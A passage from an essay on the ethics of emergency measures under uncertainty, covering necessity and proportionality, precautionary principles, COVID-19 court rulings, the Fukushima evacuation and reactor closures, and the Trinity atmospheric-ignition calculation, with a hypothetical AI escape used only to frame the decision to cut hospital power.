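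Lazar gives no such weights and calls the trade-off unstructured. His examples also concern a defender who bears most of the extra risk himself. Officials who choose the gentler option mostly put the extra risk on the people the system threatens, who may not have agreed to it either.

Doubt about the danger makes necessity harder to satisfy. Lazar argues that if the threat may not be real or the targets may not be liable, the harm a defender inflicts carries more weight and the protection he gains carries less. In an extreme case, the defender may have to do nothing or use means that are very unlikely to work. Lazar thinks soldiers are usually in a worse position than people defending themselves at home, because soldiers rely on ambiguous second-hand information and seldom know whether killing one enemy will help end the threat. Officials who act on an unverified alert are in much the same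 position as soldiers.

Necessity also depends on who compares the options. In one of Lazar's cases, three people face three attackers. Each can save himself only by killing his attacker, but together they could subdue all three without killing anyone. If each reasonably expects the others to shoot, each may satisfy necessity by shooting, yet Lazar holds that they act wrongly as a group if they form the right kind of collective. An electricity company, a telecoms regulator and a cloud provider could make the same mistake if each shut down its own network when one coordinated shutdown would have been enough.

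Officials may lack alternatives because of their own earlier choices. Suppose someone throws away his Taser during an attack and then has to shoot the attacker. Many people would deny that the shooting was necessary. Jonas Haeg argues that when the threatener isn't culpable, such choices make the harm harder to justify but don't rule it out. Patients are even less responsible for the danger than a blameless threatener, so the same reasoning seems to count against officials who failed to install a narrower switch years earlier when they could have.

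### Judging by the facts, the evidence or the agent's beliefs

People can judge a measure by what was true, by what the available evidence supported, or by what the decision-maker believed, and each standard can support a different decision.

Suppose a faulty sensor triggers an alert that an AI system has escaped, when none has. The duty official is certain that the system has spread across the whole site and will kill 1,000 people. She could open the logs in two minutes, but she doesn't. Based on the evidence in the logs, there is a 30% chance of an escape, and any escaped system would still be in one building. Isolating that building would kill two patients and stop a system inside it. Cutting the power to the site would kill 40 patients and stop a system anywhere on the site.

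| Standard | State of affairs | What the official should do |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Nothing has escaped | Nothing, because any death would be pointless |
| Evidence | 30% chance of an escape, confined to one building | Isolate the building, which prevents 300 expected deaths and kills two people; cutting all the power kills 38 more for no benefit |
| Belief | The system is certainly loose across the site | Cut all the power, because isolating one building would fail |

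Lazar favours the evidence standard for determining what justifies defensive harm. In one of his examples, a defender shoots an attacker because he doesn't know, and could not be expected to know, about a hidden button that would have raised a barrier between them. Judged by the facts, the killing was unnecessary. But there is almost always some way to stop an attacker without killing her, even if the defender doesn't know it, so lethal defence would almost never be permissible if judged by the facts. In another example, a defender throws a grenade when he could have fired a single shot, and by luck both the attacker and a bystander survive. Under the evidence standard, he was still wrong to take the risk.

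The belief standard excuses carelessness too easily, since the official in the example would have been less free to act if she had read the logs. *Duty and Doubt* similarly argues that "first do no harm" is plausible only if it refers to the information that doctors ought to have. Even if an official with an hour to decide can't find everything, she can be expected to read a file that takes two minutes.

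Beliefs still affect how serious a wrong is. Lazar, in *Risky Killing*, argues that killing an innocent person is worse if the killer took a greater risk of doing so, judged by the killer's own sincere estimate of the probabilities. The facts also matter afterwards, because once the sensor turns out to have been faulty, the families of the dead patients have a strong claim to compensation even if the official acted reasonably.

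The evidence standard still needs a way to combine the possibilities. Patrick Tomlin, author of *Violence in proportion* (2025), has argued that simply comparing expected harm with expected good is flawed. An invented case shows one reason to doubt this method. A man raises his hand, and there is a 99% chance that he is about to slap someone and a 1% chance that he is about to detonate a bomb that will kill 200 people. Only killing him will stop him. Killing him would save two lives on average and take one, but there is a 99% chance that he has threatened nothing that would make him liable to be killed. Someone might still defend killing him, but they would have to treat him as a probably innocent person sacrificed for others, and a comparison of averages leaves this out.

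### When a catastrophe overrides the rules

The limits on harming people discussed so far depend on weighing harms against benefits. Many people also accept rules that forbid certain harms whatever the benefits, such as the rule against deliberately killing civilians. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the political philosopher Michael Walzer argues that even this rule can be overridden in a "supreme emergency", which requires a danger that is both imminent and of an unusual and horrifying kind.

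Walzer's main example is Britain's bombing of German cities in the Second World War. The bombers deliberately attacked civilians, so the doctrine of double effect could not excuse the raids. Walzer thinks the raids may have been justified while Britain faced Nazi Germany without strong allies and had few other ways to fight back. Nobody knew whether the bombing would prevent defeat, and he describes the decision as betting a definite crime against the immeasurable evil it might prevent. The justification lapsed once the Soviet Union and the United States had joined the war and the danger of defeat had receded. The raids continued until the spring of 1945, and most of the German civilians they killed died after that point. Walzer also thinks leaders who rightly break the rule are still guilty of breaking it.

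Threshold deontology generalises the idea. It holds that some acts are forbidden even when they would do more good than harm, unless the harm they would prevent is large enough. A threshold deontologist might forbid torturing one innocent person to save five people but allow it if it would save a city.

The legal philosopher Larry Alexander objects that any threshold is arbitrary. If the threshold is 1,000 lives, nobody may kill an innocent person to save 999, but one more person in danger makes the killing permissible. A common reply is that many real distinctions have no sharp boundary. Nobody can say how many hairs a man must lose to become bald, but some men are clearly bald. This reply is convincing for clear cases but doesn't much help officials whose case is near the boundary.

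Uncertainty also makes it harder to say when the threshold for suspending a prohibition has been met. Suppose the threshold is 1,000 deaths and officials face a one-in-a-million chance of 8 billion deaths. The expected toll is 8,000, so if the threshold applies to expected deaths, a very unlikely catastrophe can suspend the prohibition, which brings back the problem of fanaticism. If the danger must also be probable, the theory needs a second threshold, for probability, which can also be criticized as arbitrary. Walzer's requirement that the danger be imminent helps exclude improbable dangers, because an imminent danger usually leaves evidence that other people can examine.

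Governments also have an interest in declaring supreme emergencies. Almost any state that is losing a war can describe defeat as an unprecedented horror. Defenders of the doctrine reply that leaders can abuse any exception to a rule, so false declarations are no special objection to this one. But the British example shows that a true declaration can cause problems too, because even if the emergency was genuine at first, the practice it was supposed to justify continued for years after it ended.

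### The legal test and how courts applied it to COVID-19

Courts in many countries use a structured test to decide whether a government may restrict a right. Ondřejek and Horák (2024), in *Proportionality during Times of Crisis*, use three steps and note that other writers put the legitimacy of the aim before them:

1. **Legitimate aim.** The restriction must serve a purpose that the government may pursue, such as protecting health.
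2. **Suitability.** It must be capable of advancing that purpose.
3. **Necessity.** There must be no alternative that works at least as well and restricts the right less.
4. **Balance.** The benefit must be in proper proportion to the harm to the right.

A curfew might fail at any of these steps. A government might impose it to prevent protests, it might have no effect on infections, a limit on indoor gatherings might work just as well, or the curfew might prevent a handful of infections by confining millions of people.

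Ondřejek and Horák explain that in normal times courts hold uncertainty against the government. Early in an epidemic this would defeat many measures, since nobody can yet show how well they work. They therefore propose that during an emergency the uncertainty should count against those who challenge the measure. A court would strike it down only if the evidence already available showed that it was manifestly unsuitable, unnecessary or disproportionate.

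The German legal theorist Robert Alexy's weight formula shows how much this choice can matter at the last step. Alexy multiplies the seriousness of the interference with a right by the right's abstract importance and by the reliability of the assumptions behind that assessment. He then divides the result by the same product for the public interest. If the ratio is above 1, the right prevails. Suppose the right and the public interest are equally important in the abstract, and a serious interference and a serious benefit each score 4. The interference is certain, so its reliability scores 1, while the benefit is only plausible, so its reliability scores ½. The ratio is (4 × 1) ÷ (4 × ½) = 2, and the government loses. If the court doesn't discount the benefit for uncertainty, the ratio is 1, and Alexy leaves ties to the legislature, so the measure stands.

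Ondřejek and Horák define an emergency partly by the scarcity of information. This seems to imply that courts should become less lenient as evidence accumulates, particularly if the government has had time to gather it.

Some courts ruled against government restrictions during the pandemic. In May 2020 France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, ordered the government to change its general ban on religious gatherings. France already allowed gatherings of up to ten people in other public places, so the judge could identify a less restrictive option without settling any scientific dispute.

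In November 2021, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court upheld a federal law that had closed schools to ordinary in-person teaching in districts with high infection rates. The court recognised a right to school education and treated the closures as a serious interference with it. Experts disagreed about how well regular testing would have protected open schools. The court held that where the science was unclear, parliament's assessment of the information it had only needed to be tenable. It also gave weight to the law's duration of about ten weeks and to the provision of distance teaching.

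### Birch's tests for border and school closures

In *Preparing for the next pandemic*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch (2024) doubts that judges or economists should settle such questions. He argues that cost-benefit analysis requires more precise probabilities than scientists can provide early in a pandemic. It normally assumes that people ought to be neutral about risk, although someone may reasonably prefer four years of healthy life for certain to an even chance of ten years or none. He also doubts that there is a common unit for fairly comparing children's lost education with the lives that closing schools might save.

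Birch would instead have a randomly chosen assembly of 150 to 300 citizens apply four tests with help from experts:

- **Permissibility in principle:** the measure must not violate an absolute right, such as freedom from torture, or depart too far from shared moral values.
- **Adequacy:** it must reduce the risk to an acceptable level or, if that is impossible, by as much as any permissible option can.
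- **Reasonable necessity:** it must not impose harms beyond those reasonably needed for adequacy.
- **Consistency:** it must fit with other current measures, any break with past practice must have a justification, and the measure must not create a new threat serious enough to call for its own reversal.

Australia, New Zealand and Taiwan closed their borders to foreigners in March 2020 and made returning citizens quarantine. Birch finds this permissible in principle, because even the right to enter one's own country isn't absolute under international law. The closures might only have delayed an epidemic, but a package that included them could plausibly have reduced the risk as much as any other. He has more doubts about necessity. Australia capped the number of arrivals to match its quarantine capacity, and an assembly would have had to decide whether some citizens could have isolated at home.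 On consistency, he notes that closing borders can cause food shortages in countries that depend on imports.

*Grounded Kiwis v Minister of Health* (2022) raised a similar question about necessity. New Zealand's High Court accepted that the government could require quarantine, but found that the way it allocated scarce quarantine places in late 2021 had unjustifiably kept some citizens out of the country, because the system took too little account of individual need and of how long people had waited.

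Birch shows how uncertain advisers were about the effects of school closures. In March 2020, British modellers were almost certain that closing schools wouldn't make the epidemic worse. They estimated that it would lower the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects, by 10% to 20%. They didn't know whether that would bring the number below 1, which would make the epidemic shrink. In January 2021, with schools closed, the estimate was between 0.7 and 1.1, and advisers thought that reopening would multiply it by 1.1 to 1.5, giving a result between 0.77 and 1.65. Reopening might therefore have made the epidemic grow quickly, or the closures might not have been needed to keep it shrinking.

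Education isn't an absolute right, so school closures pass Birch's first test. The advisers could also reasonably judge that a package with closures would protect at least as well as one without them. Necessity favours partial closures where they are enough. Birch finds consistency the most difficult test. Lewis and colleagues argued in the *British Medical Journal* in 2021 that closures risked such severe harm to children that precaution required keeping schools open. Birch thinks this objection would have been very strong against a strategy that modellers at Imperial College London described in March 2020, which would have kept schools closed for about two-thirds of the time until a vaccine arrived.

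He declines to say which closures were proportionate, because he thinks citizens should decide. He finds it plausible that an assembly would have accepted one long closure in 2020 and another in early 2021, but less likely that it would have accepted indefinite, repeated closures.

Birch's adequacy test is open to Lazar's objection to maximising protection first and minimising harm afterwards. If no option makes the risk acceptable, an adequate measure has to reduce it as much as any permissible option can. Suppose that a package with full school closures prevents 1% more deaths than one with partial closures. Only the full closures are then adequate, so they are also necessary for adequacy, however much more they harm children. An assembly could still object under the consistency test, but only if the harm to children amounted to a serious new threat. Comparing the two packages directly,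 as Lazar recommends, would allow the assembly to reject full closures if they did much more harm to children for a small gain in protection.

### Later evidence on the harm of closures

Most of the evidence on how closures affected children appeared after the first closures began. Under the evidence standard, it therefore counts more heavily against later closures than against those of March 2020.

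Betthäuser, Bach-Mortensen and Engzell (2023) combined 42 studies from 15 countries in *Nature Human Behaviour*. They estimated that pupils had lost about 35% of a normal school year's learning, and that the deficit appeared early in the pandemic and persisted. Children from poorer families lost more. Birch suggests that a defender of one or two school closures could reply that a good enough recovery programme would prevent long-term damage. The persistent deficit weakens this reply, although it doesn't prove that better programmes would have failed.

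These figures measure learning during the whole pandemic, which included illness, bereavement and unemployment as well as school closures. Research on mental health has the same limitation. Viner and colleagues (2022) reviewed 36 studies from 11 countries and found more distress among children during the first wave, but could not separate the effect of school closures from that of the wider lockdowns.

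Sweden kept schools open for most children up to the age of 15, which makes it a useful comparison. Hallin and colleagues (2022) found no learning loss in the reading results of about 97,000 Swedish primary pupils. But in the OECD's PISA tests, Swedish 15-year-olds scored about 20 points lower in mathematics in 2022 than in 2018, while the average fall across OECD countries was about 15 points. Most of the Swedish pupils tested in 2022 had been in year groups whose schools stayed open in the spring of 2020.

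## Precautionary rules and whether they also forbid the remedy

Lewis and colleagues argued that the precautionary principle required keeping schools open, though people more often use it to justify restrictions. Turner and Hartzell (2004) report in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* that the philosopher Neil Manson found three parts in every version of the principle: a damage condition, which specifies the harm that counts; a knowledge condition, which specifies how good the evidence must be; and a remedy. A version is more demanding if it applies to smaller harms, accepts weaker evidence or prescribes a harsher remedy.

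### What the rules require

Most versions come from environmental policy. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein have proposed narrower rules for the gravest threats.

| Rule | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak precaution | A threat is serious or irreversible. Someone wants to postpone protection because the science is uncertain. | Uncertainty is not a good enough reason to postpone it. |
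| Strong precaution | An activity threatens health or the environment. Nobody has fully established cause and effect. | Take precautions, and make the activity's proponents show that it is safe. |
| Maximin | Every option has a worst possible outcome. One option's worst outcome is better than all the others'. | Choose that option. |
| Gardiner's rule | The same as maximin, and four further conditions hold. | Choose that option. |
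| Sunstein's rule | A catastrophe is possible. Nobody can assign it a probability. | Take precautions against the worst case. |

The best-known weak version is in the Rio Declaration, which a United Nations conference adopted in 1992. Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, finds such versions sensible, but he has also called them trivial, saying everyone already follows them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* disputes this, because regulators have often used the lack of proof as a reason not to act. For example, they disregarded the dangers of asbestos until researchers established its link with lung disease.

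In the power-cut example, weak precaution means officials may not delay the cut merely because they aren't certain that the AI system has escaped, but they may still delay it because patients would die. Turner and Hartzell point out that people can take no precautions at all and still comply with the Rio version, as long as they don't give scientific uncertainty as their reason.

The Wingspread Statement, which about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists drew up in 1998, is stronger because it puts the burden of proof on the proponent of a risky activity. The proponent must meet some standard short of proving absolute safety. In an emergency it may be unclear who the proponent is, because the company that runs the AI system and the officials who want to cut the power to a hospital are both promoting risky activities.

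Maximin ignores probabilities. In one of the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples, one option yields 7 or 6 and another yields 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first because its worst result is 6 rather than 5, even if the second has a 99% chance of yielding 15.

Maximin can forbid drastic precautions, although people often think it favours them. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson imagines a lake that seems to be dying for reasons nobody understands. Adding iron acetate might save it, but would harm animals that drink the water. The lake's death counts as −12 and the harm to the animals as −5.

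| | Iron would save the lake | The lake will recover anyway | The lake will die anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Add iron** | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| **Do nothing** | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Maximin advises doing nothing, because the worst outcome of doing nothing is −12 and the worst outcome of adding iron is −17. Minimax regret, a rival rule, compares each outcome with the best one achievable in the same circumstances. Adding iron falls short of that best outcome by at most 5 and doing nothing by as much as 7, so minimax regret favours adding iron. Hansson thinks maximin gives the more precautionary answer here.

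The power cut has the same structure. If it fails, the AI system spreads and the patients also die, which is worse than anything that can happen if officials leave the power on. Maximin therefore forbids the cut even if it is 99% likely to work. The rule forbids any remedy that is certain to do harm and might fail to prevent the worst outcome.

Gardiner (2006) limits maximin to cases that meet four conditions, which he adapts from the political philosopher John Rawls:

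1. Nobody can know the probabilities of the outcomes, or any estimate would be extremely insecure.
2. The decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

Gardiner's everyday example is buying insurance, where the premium is a tolerable loss and the policy rules out a ruinous one. Cutting the power kills patients and may not stop the system, so it offers no such guarantee against ruin, and Gardiner's rule gives officials no reason to order it.

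In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Steel objects that Gardiner's conditions make the decision too easy. If a precaution imposes only a slight burden and is certain to prevent a catastrophe, many other decision rules also recommend it, and the example gives little guidance for cases where the precaution is burdensome or unreliable. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes even the claim that Gardiner's rule matches our intuitions about the standard environmental cases.

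In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) bases his rule partly on the claim that people sometimes fail to appreciate how much a truly catastrophic loss adds to expected harm. He also argues that politicians may delay unjustifiably when a precaution costs money now and its benefits are far in the future. That argument is weaker in an emergency, when the costs and benefits may arrive on the same day. His *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) adds a separate principle for irreversible harms, under which regulators pay to keep the option of preventing the harm later.

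A rule can also give extra weight to the worst case without letting it decide everything. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) defends such rules by appealing to people's aversion to risk rather than their dislike of unknown probabilities. But someone averse to risk should worry about the worst a remedy can do as well as the worst the danger can do.

### How a demand for action becomes a ban on it

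Manson gave the name "catastrophe principle" to a version in which the mere possibility of a catastrophe is enough to require a remedy. His objection, applied to the power cut, runs as follows:

1. If a course of action might cause a catastrophe, officials must not take it.
2. For all anyone knows, leaving the power on might cause a catastrophe.
3. Officials must therefore cut the power.
4. For all anyone knows, cutting the power might also cause a catastrophe.
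5. Officials must therefore not cut the power.

Steps 3 and 5 contradict each other. Turner and Hartzell compare the objection to a well-known reply to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because unbelief might bring eternal punishment. The reply is that, for all anyone knows, God punishes people who believe for that reason and rewards those who follow the evidence.

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) similarly argues that strong precaution in regulation "leads in no direction at all", because every step, including doing nothing, creates some risk to health or the environment. In *The Precautionary Principle, Evidence-Based Medicine, and Decision Theory in Public Health Evaluation*, Fischer and Ghelardi (2016) use new nuclear power plants to illustrate the difficulty. Building them produces radioactive waste and may help nuclear weapons spread,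 but continuing to burn coal adds carbon dioxide to the atmosphere.

The objection doesn't assume that the two risks are equal. It needs only the weaker premise that both of them satisfy the rule's conditions.

Sunstein attributes the precautionary principle's popularity partly to "system neglect", in which people concentrate on one hazard and overlook what happens elsewhere when a government tries to remove it. People also dislike losses more than they value equivalent gains, so they notice what a new technology might take away and forget what they would lose by stopping it. An official focused on an escaped AI system might similarly forget the pharmacy chain that uses the same building.

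The philosopher Martin Peterson raises a different objection, that precaution conflicts with other requirements of rational choice. Boyer-Kassem (2017) sets out Peterson's 2006 theorem in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*. Under a minimal version of the principle, we should prefer an act that is sufficiently less likely than another to lead to a fatal outcome, provided that the fatal outcomes are equally bad and not negligibly unlikely. Peterson proves that this contradicts three other conditions taken together. Two are standard: preferences must form a complete and consistent ordering, and nobody should prefer an act that does no better than another in any circumstance. The third is that some reduction in the chance of a fatal outcome can always balance a worse prospect of ordinary benefits.

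Boyer-Kassem rejects that balancing condition because the point of precaution is that ordinary benefits can't compensate for some disasters. He also notes that Peterson's version compares acts only by the most likely fatal outcome of each. Suppose that waiting has a 2% chance of one disaster, while cutting the power has a 1% chance of each of three equally bad disasters that cannot happen together. Peterson's version could favour cutting the power, although its total chance of disaster is 3%. These replies keep the theorem from settling the matter, but they don't answer Manson's objection, which doesn't depend on any of Peterson's conditions.

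### Whether a threshold or a comparison removes the contradiction

Most defenders of precaution reply that a threat must be plausible before it counts. Hopster reports that the philosopher Henry Shue calls this an "anti-paranoia requirement" and that Gardiner limits his rule to realistic outcomes. David Resnik, another philosopher, thinks a threat can be plausible if scientific arguments support it, even when we consider it almost impossible, so the requirement isn't always a cut-off for probability.

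A plausibility threshold defeats the catastrophe principle and many far-fetched objections to remedies. Officials could ignore a suggestion that cutting the power might start a nuclear war if nobody could describe how. But Steel points out that the contradiction returns whenever the remedy's harmful effects are plausible too. In emergencies they often are. Engineers may know which hospital wards will lose electricity, while the only evidence that an AI system has escaped is a single ambiguous alert. A threshold high enough to exclude the hospital deaths would also exclude the escape.

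Turner and Hartzell point out that if the threshold for applying the precautionary principle is too high, officials need so much evidence that the principle no longer helps them act under uncertainty.

Another suggestion, from the philosopher Per Sandin, is to apply the principle only to the danger that matters in context. For example, doctors who give a surgical patient antibiotics are taking a precaution against infection, not against resistant bacteria. Steel finds no justification for leaving out a serious side effect in this way. He also rejects an appeal to the idea that doing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. A government that imposes a restriction is itself acting, so the idea counts against any restriction that causes harm.

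Steel's solution is to define proportionality by two requirements. This definition differs from the legal proportionality test that courts applied to pandemic restrictions.

- **Consistency:** the version of the principle that recommends a precaution must not also recommend against it.
- **Efficiency:** among the precautions that pass the consistency test, the less costly should be preferred.

Suppose officials have credible evidence that an escaped AI system could kill 20,000 people. They adopt a rule against any course of action that credible evidence shows could kill more than 1,000 people. The same rule forbids a regional blackout, which could kill 3,000. Cutting the power to one site could kill 50, and isolating one building could kill five, so the rule permits both. If either would stop the system, isolating the building is the more efficient choice because it puts fewer lives at risk.

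The result depends on the figure of 1,000. If officials raise it to 5,000, the blackout also passes, and if they lower it to 20, even the site cut fails. Steel recommends choosing a safety target first, and then the least demanding evidence requirement that still gives consistent results. This order makes it harder to design a rule around a favourite remedy, although the target is still a judgement about values.

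Consistency removes the contradiction, but sometimes it does so by leaving officials without an answer, and they have to decide on some other basis. If the danger and every available remedy could do equally grave harm, on equally good evidence, no version of the principle can recommend a remedy. Steel accepts this limit and illustrates it with the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

The most direct reply is to compare the risks. In *Risk vs. Risk* (1995), John Graham and Jonathan Wiener use "target risk" for the danger a policy is meant to reduce and "countervailing risk" for any danger the policy creates. They ask whether the countervailing risk falls on the same people as the target risk and whether it is the same kind of risk.

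Officials can avoid the contradiction between two absolute prohibitions by choosing the option with the smaller overall risk. But comparing risks requires at least rough estimates of how likely and how large they are, and precautionary rules were supposed to work without such estimates. If the estimates are available, the comparison becomes one of expected value, perhaps with extra weight on catastrophes. If they aren't, officials can rank the options only when one risk is clearly worse.

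Defenders of precaution say that such clear cases are common. The economist Alan Randall argues that Sunstein's objection depends on an unstated assumption that the risks of acting and not acting are usually balanced. Steel's review of past regulation found many serious harms that followed delay. It also found that supposed cases of excessive precaution had often involved no regulation, or mild and easily reversed measures such as a warning label on American products containing the sweetener saccharin. This is good evidence for regulating chemicals sooner, but weaker evidence for emergency measures, which can kill people within hours.

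### The evacuation around Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami disabled the cooling systems of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three of its reactors melted down. That evening the government ordered everyone within 3 kilometres to leave. It extended the zone to 10 kilometres the next morning and to 20 by that night. About 154,000 people eventually had to evacuate, according to Unintended Consequences' blog post *Should We Reevaluate the Precautionary Principle?*

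The post reports an estimated 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and a projected 130 from radiation, both figures taken from a paper by the economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi. The radiation projection is much less certain than it looks. A 2012 model by John Ten Hoeve and Mark Jacobson also gave a central estimate of 130 cancer deaths worldwide, but with a range of 15 to 1,100.

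The number of evacuation deaths depends on how officials count them. Japanese municipalities certify "disaster-related deaths" so that families can claim condolence payments, and the total for Fukushima Prefecture later passed 2,300. That total includes some people who would have had to move anyway because the tsunami had destroyed their homes.

Comparing 1,232 with 130 also doesn't show the evacuation's net effect on deaths. The evacuation reduced people's exposure to radiation, so its net effect is the deaths it caused minus the radiation deaths it prevented. As the blog post notes, Neidell and his co-authors didn't estimate the deaths it prevented.

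Tanigawa and colleagues (2012) reported in *The Lancet* that more than 50 hospital and nursing-home patients died during or soon after the Fukushima evacuation, probably from causes such as hypothermia, dehydration and the worsening of existing illnesses. Nomura and colleagues (2013) studied five nursing homes in Minamisoma, a city north of the plant, and found that residents' risk of death was about 2.7 times as high after the evacuation as before. The increase varied greatly between homes, and the distance travelled didn't explain the variation, so the way staff moved and cared for residents may have mattered more than the move itself.

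Murakami and colleagues (2015) compared the life expectancy lost through the hurried evacuation of nursing homes after the Fukushima accident with the loss that residents and staff would have suffered from different doses of radiation. The evacuation caused a greater loss than even a dose of 100 millisieverts would have, which is five times the annual level that the government later used to decide which areas outside the 20-kilometre zone to evacuate.

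Waddington and colleagues (2017) assessed relocation by comparing its cost with what people could reasonably be expected to pay for the extra life expectancy it brings. By that standard, they could not justify relocating any of the Fukushima evacuees. Even in the worst-affected town, staying would have shortened residents' lives by less than three months on average. This average gives no special weight to children, who are more sensitive to radiation. The method also leaves out the distress of living on contaminated land, though relocation caused distress of its own.

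Much of this evidence wasn't available in March 2011. Officials knew that the reactors had lost cooling, but not how much radioactive material would escape. The wind carried most of it over the Pacific, but nobody could have relied on that. Two weeks after the earthquake, Shunsuke Kondo, the head of Japan's Atomic Energy Commission, gave the prime minister a worst-case scenario in which people up to 170 kilometres away might have to leave. Given what they knew in the first days, officials could reasonably order healthy residents out of the 20-kilometre zone.

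That defence doesn't extend to moving frail patients on long journeys without adequate medical care. Officials didn't need to predict the release to know that such journeys were dangerous. Gardiner's conditions also distinguish healthy families from frail patients. For a healthy family, evacuation prevented heavy exposure and caused disruption they could bear. A bedridden patient had no such guarantee, and might have been safer sheltering indoors until staff could arrange a proper transfer. The defence is also weaker for long relocations, because within weeks officials could measure radiation on the ground and revise their decisions.

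### The closure of Japan's other reactors

Japan's remaining reactors closed one by one, not under a single emergency order. Operators shut them down for routine inspections and then could not restart them because the government demanded new safety checks and local politicians withheld consent. By May 2012 none was running. Power companies burned more imported fossil fuel, and electricity became more expensive.

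Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi compared regions of Japan that had depended on nuclear power to different degrees. According to Unintended Consequences, electricity prices rose by as much as 40% in regions that had relied on it heavily and by 10% where dependence was low. They estimated how much the higher prices reduced electricity use, and how much lower use raised mortality in very cold weather, since most Japanese homes use electricity for heating. They concluded that higher prices caused at least 1,280 additional deaths between 2011 and 2014 in an area with 28% of Japan's population. If the same rate applied to the whole country, the total would be about 4,600.

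The causal chain has weak points. The closures may not account for the whole increase in electricity bills, because imported fuel prices and the exchange rate also affected them. People also used less electricity because the government asked them to. In *Energy Saving May Kill* (2023), Guojun He and Takanao Tanaka found that Japan's energy-saving campaigns increased mortality, particularly on extremely hot days, because people used less air conditioning. But the estimate of 1,280 excludes deaths from the extra air pollution that fossil fuels caused.

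Neidell and his co-authors argue that the closures contributed to more deaths than the accident itself. Even if that is true, the closures may have been justified, because the deaths they could prevent were those from another accident. Suppose a second accident would have killed 1,362 people, the sum of the blog post's figures for evacuation and radiation. If the closures caused 1,280 deaths, they would have saved as many lives on average only if they had prevented an accident that was otherwise 94% likely over those four years. If a worse accident near a large city could have killed 100,000 people, an invented figure, a probability of 1.3% would have been enough, or 4.6% if the closures caused 4,600 deaths.

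In the spring of 2011 officials had reason to fear that other plants shared Fukushima's weaknesses, and they couldn't have predicted how many people would die because of higher electricity prices. But the closures lasted for years, which gave them time to learn. By July 2012 the government had allowed two reactors at Ohi to restart because it feared power shortages in the region around Osaka, so it was already weighing the dangers of nuclear power against those of doing without it. Cold weather was also well known to kill older people.

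Steel's consistency test might have missed this side effect. If the rule covers only catastrophes, it doesn't apply to a few thousand deaths spread over several winters and many cities, so the closures pass the test. A comparison of risks would have counted those deaths only if someone had thought to look for them, and Neidell and his co-authors observe that deaths from higher energy prices go largely unnoticed. The blog post criticises the government less for closing the reactors than for failing to provide a temporary electricity subsidy, which could have kept poorer households warm while the reactors stayed shut.

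## How the side effects of nuclear tests were predicted

Japanese officials could have learned from past winters how many people die when homes are cold. People who do something for the first time have no such records and must predict its side effects from theory, sometimes under a deadline. Nuclear tests show how such predictions can turn out, because physicists recorded what they expected and then measured what happened. Of the three tests discussed here, only Trinity in 1945 was close to an emergency measure. It was part of a wartime programme that the United States started because it feared Germany would build an atomic bomb first, although Germany had surrendered by the time of the test. Castle Bravo (1954) and Starfish Prime (1962) were Cold War weapons tests.

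### Whether an atomic bomb could ignite the air

In the summer of 1942, about eight physicists met in Berkeley, California, to discuss how an atomic bomb might work. One of them, Edward Teller, asked what the explosion would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei release energy if they fuse. They normally repel each other, so they fuse only at enormous temperatures, which a bomb might supply. If that fusion heated the surrounding air enough to make it fuse too, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere and kill everyone.

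Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon lead the Los Alamos laboratory, was alarmed enough to travel by train to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe, later head of the laboratory's theoretical division, did the calculations. In a 1991 interview, printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe recalled finding the reaction "incredibly unlikely" and said he thought Teller was quickly convinced. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) is more cautious. It reports that Bethe's estimates indicated the bomb would not produce the necessary temperature or pressure, but that the physicists could not yet call ignition impossible because nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

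The best-known version of the calculation is Los Alamos report LA-602, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. It dates from August 1946, thirteen months after Trinity, so nobody could have relied on the report to approve the test. Bethe said that Konopinski's work had settled the question before the test.

The calculation compares how fast a mass of hot air gains energy with how fast it loses energy:

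1. **Gain.** At a given temperature, nitrogen nuclei collide at a certain rate, and some of the collisions lead to fusion. The energy gained is the number of fusions multiplied by the energy each releases.
2. **Transfer.** The fast nuclei pass some of this energy to the electrons around them.
3. **Loss.** The electrons give off X-rays as they swerve past nuclei. The authors treated air as transparent to X-rays, so this energy escapes and cannot keep the air hot.
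4. **Comparison.** Dividing the rate of loss by the rate of gain gives what the authors called the safety factor. If it is above 1, the air cools faster than fusion can heat it, and the reaction dies out.

The safety factor falls as the temperature rises, reaching a minimum of about 1.6, at which the air still loses energy 60% faster than it gains it. This minimum occurs at over 100 billion degrees. According to *Descriptions of Nuclear Explosions*, the material of a fission bomb reaches several tens of millions of degrees, which is thousands of times cooler.

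The hot region would also have to be large. Fusion produces fast helium nuclei that travel about 57 metres through air, so they would carry their energy out of a much smaller fireball. Heating a sphere of air with a 57-metre radius to the critical temperature would take the energy from splitting more than 1,000 tonnes of nuclear material, whereas the Trinity bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium.

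Where the physics was uncertain, the authors adopted a policy of "exaggerating the dangers". They assumed that nitrogen nuclei fused far more readily than was likely, and that each fusion released the maximum energy possible from the most likely type of reaction. They also considered whether steam from the sea could help sustain the reaction by adding hydrogen to the air, and concluded that it would make no significant difference.

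The report concludes that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but that some more complicated way for the atmosphere to burn could not be ruled out. It adds that even a reaction that stopped after a few hundred metres might cause a worldwide catastrophe through the shock to the ground and radioactive contamination. It calls further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory basis in experiments.

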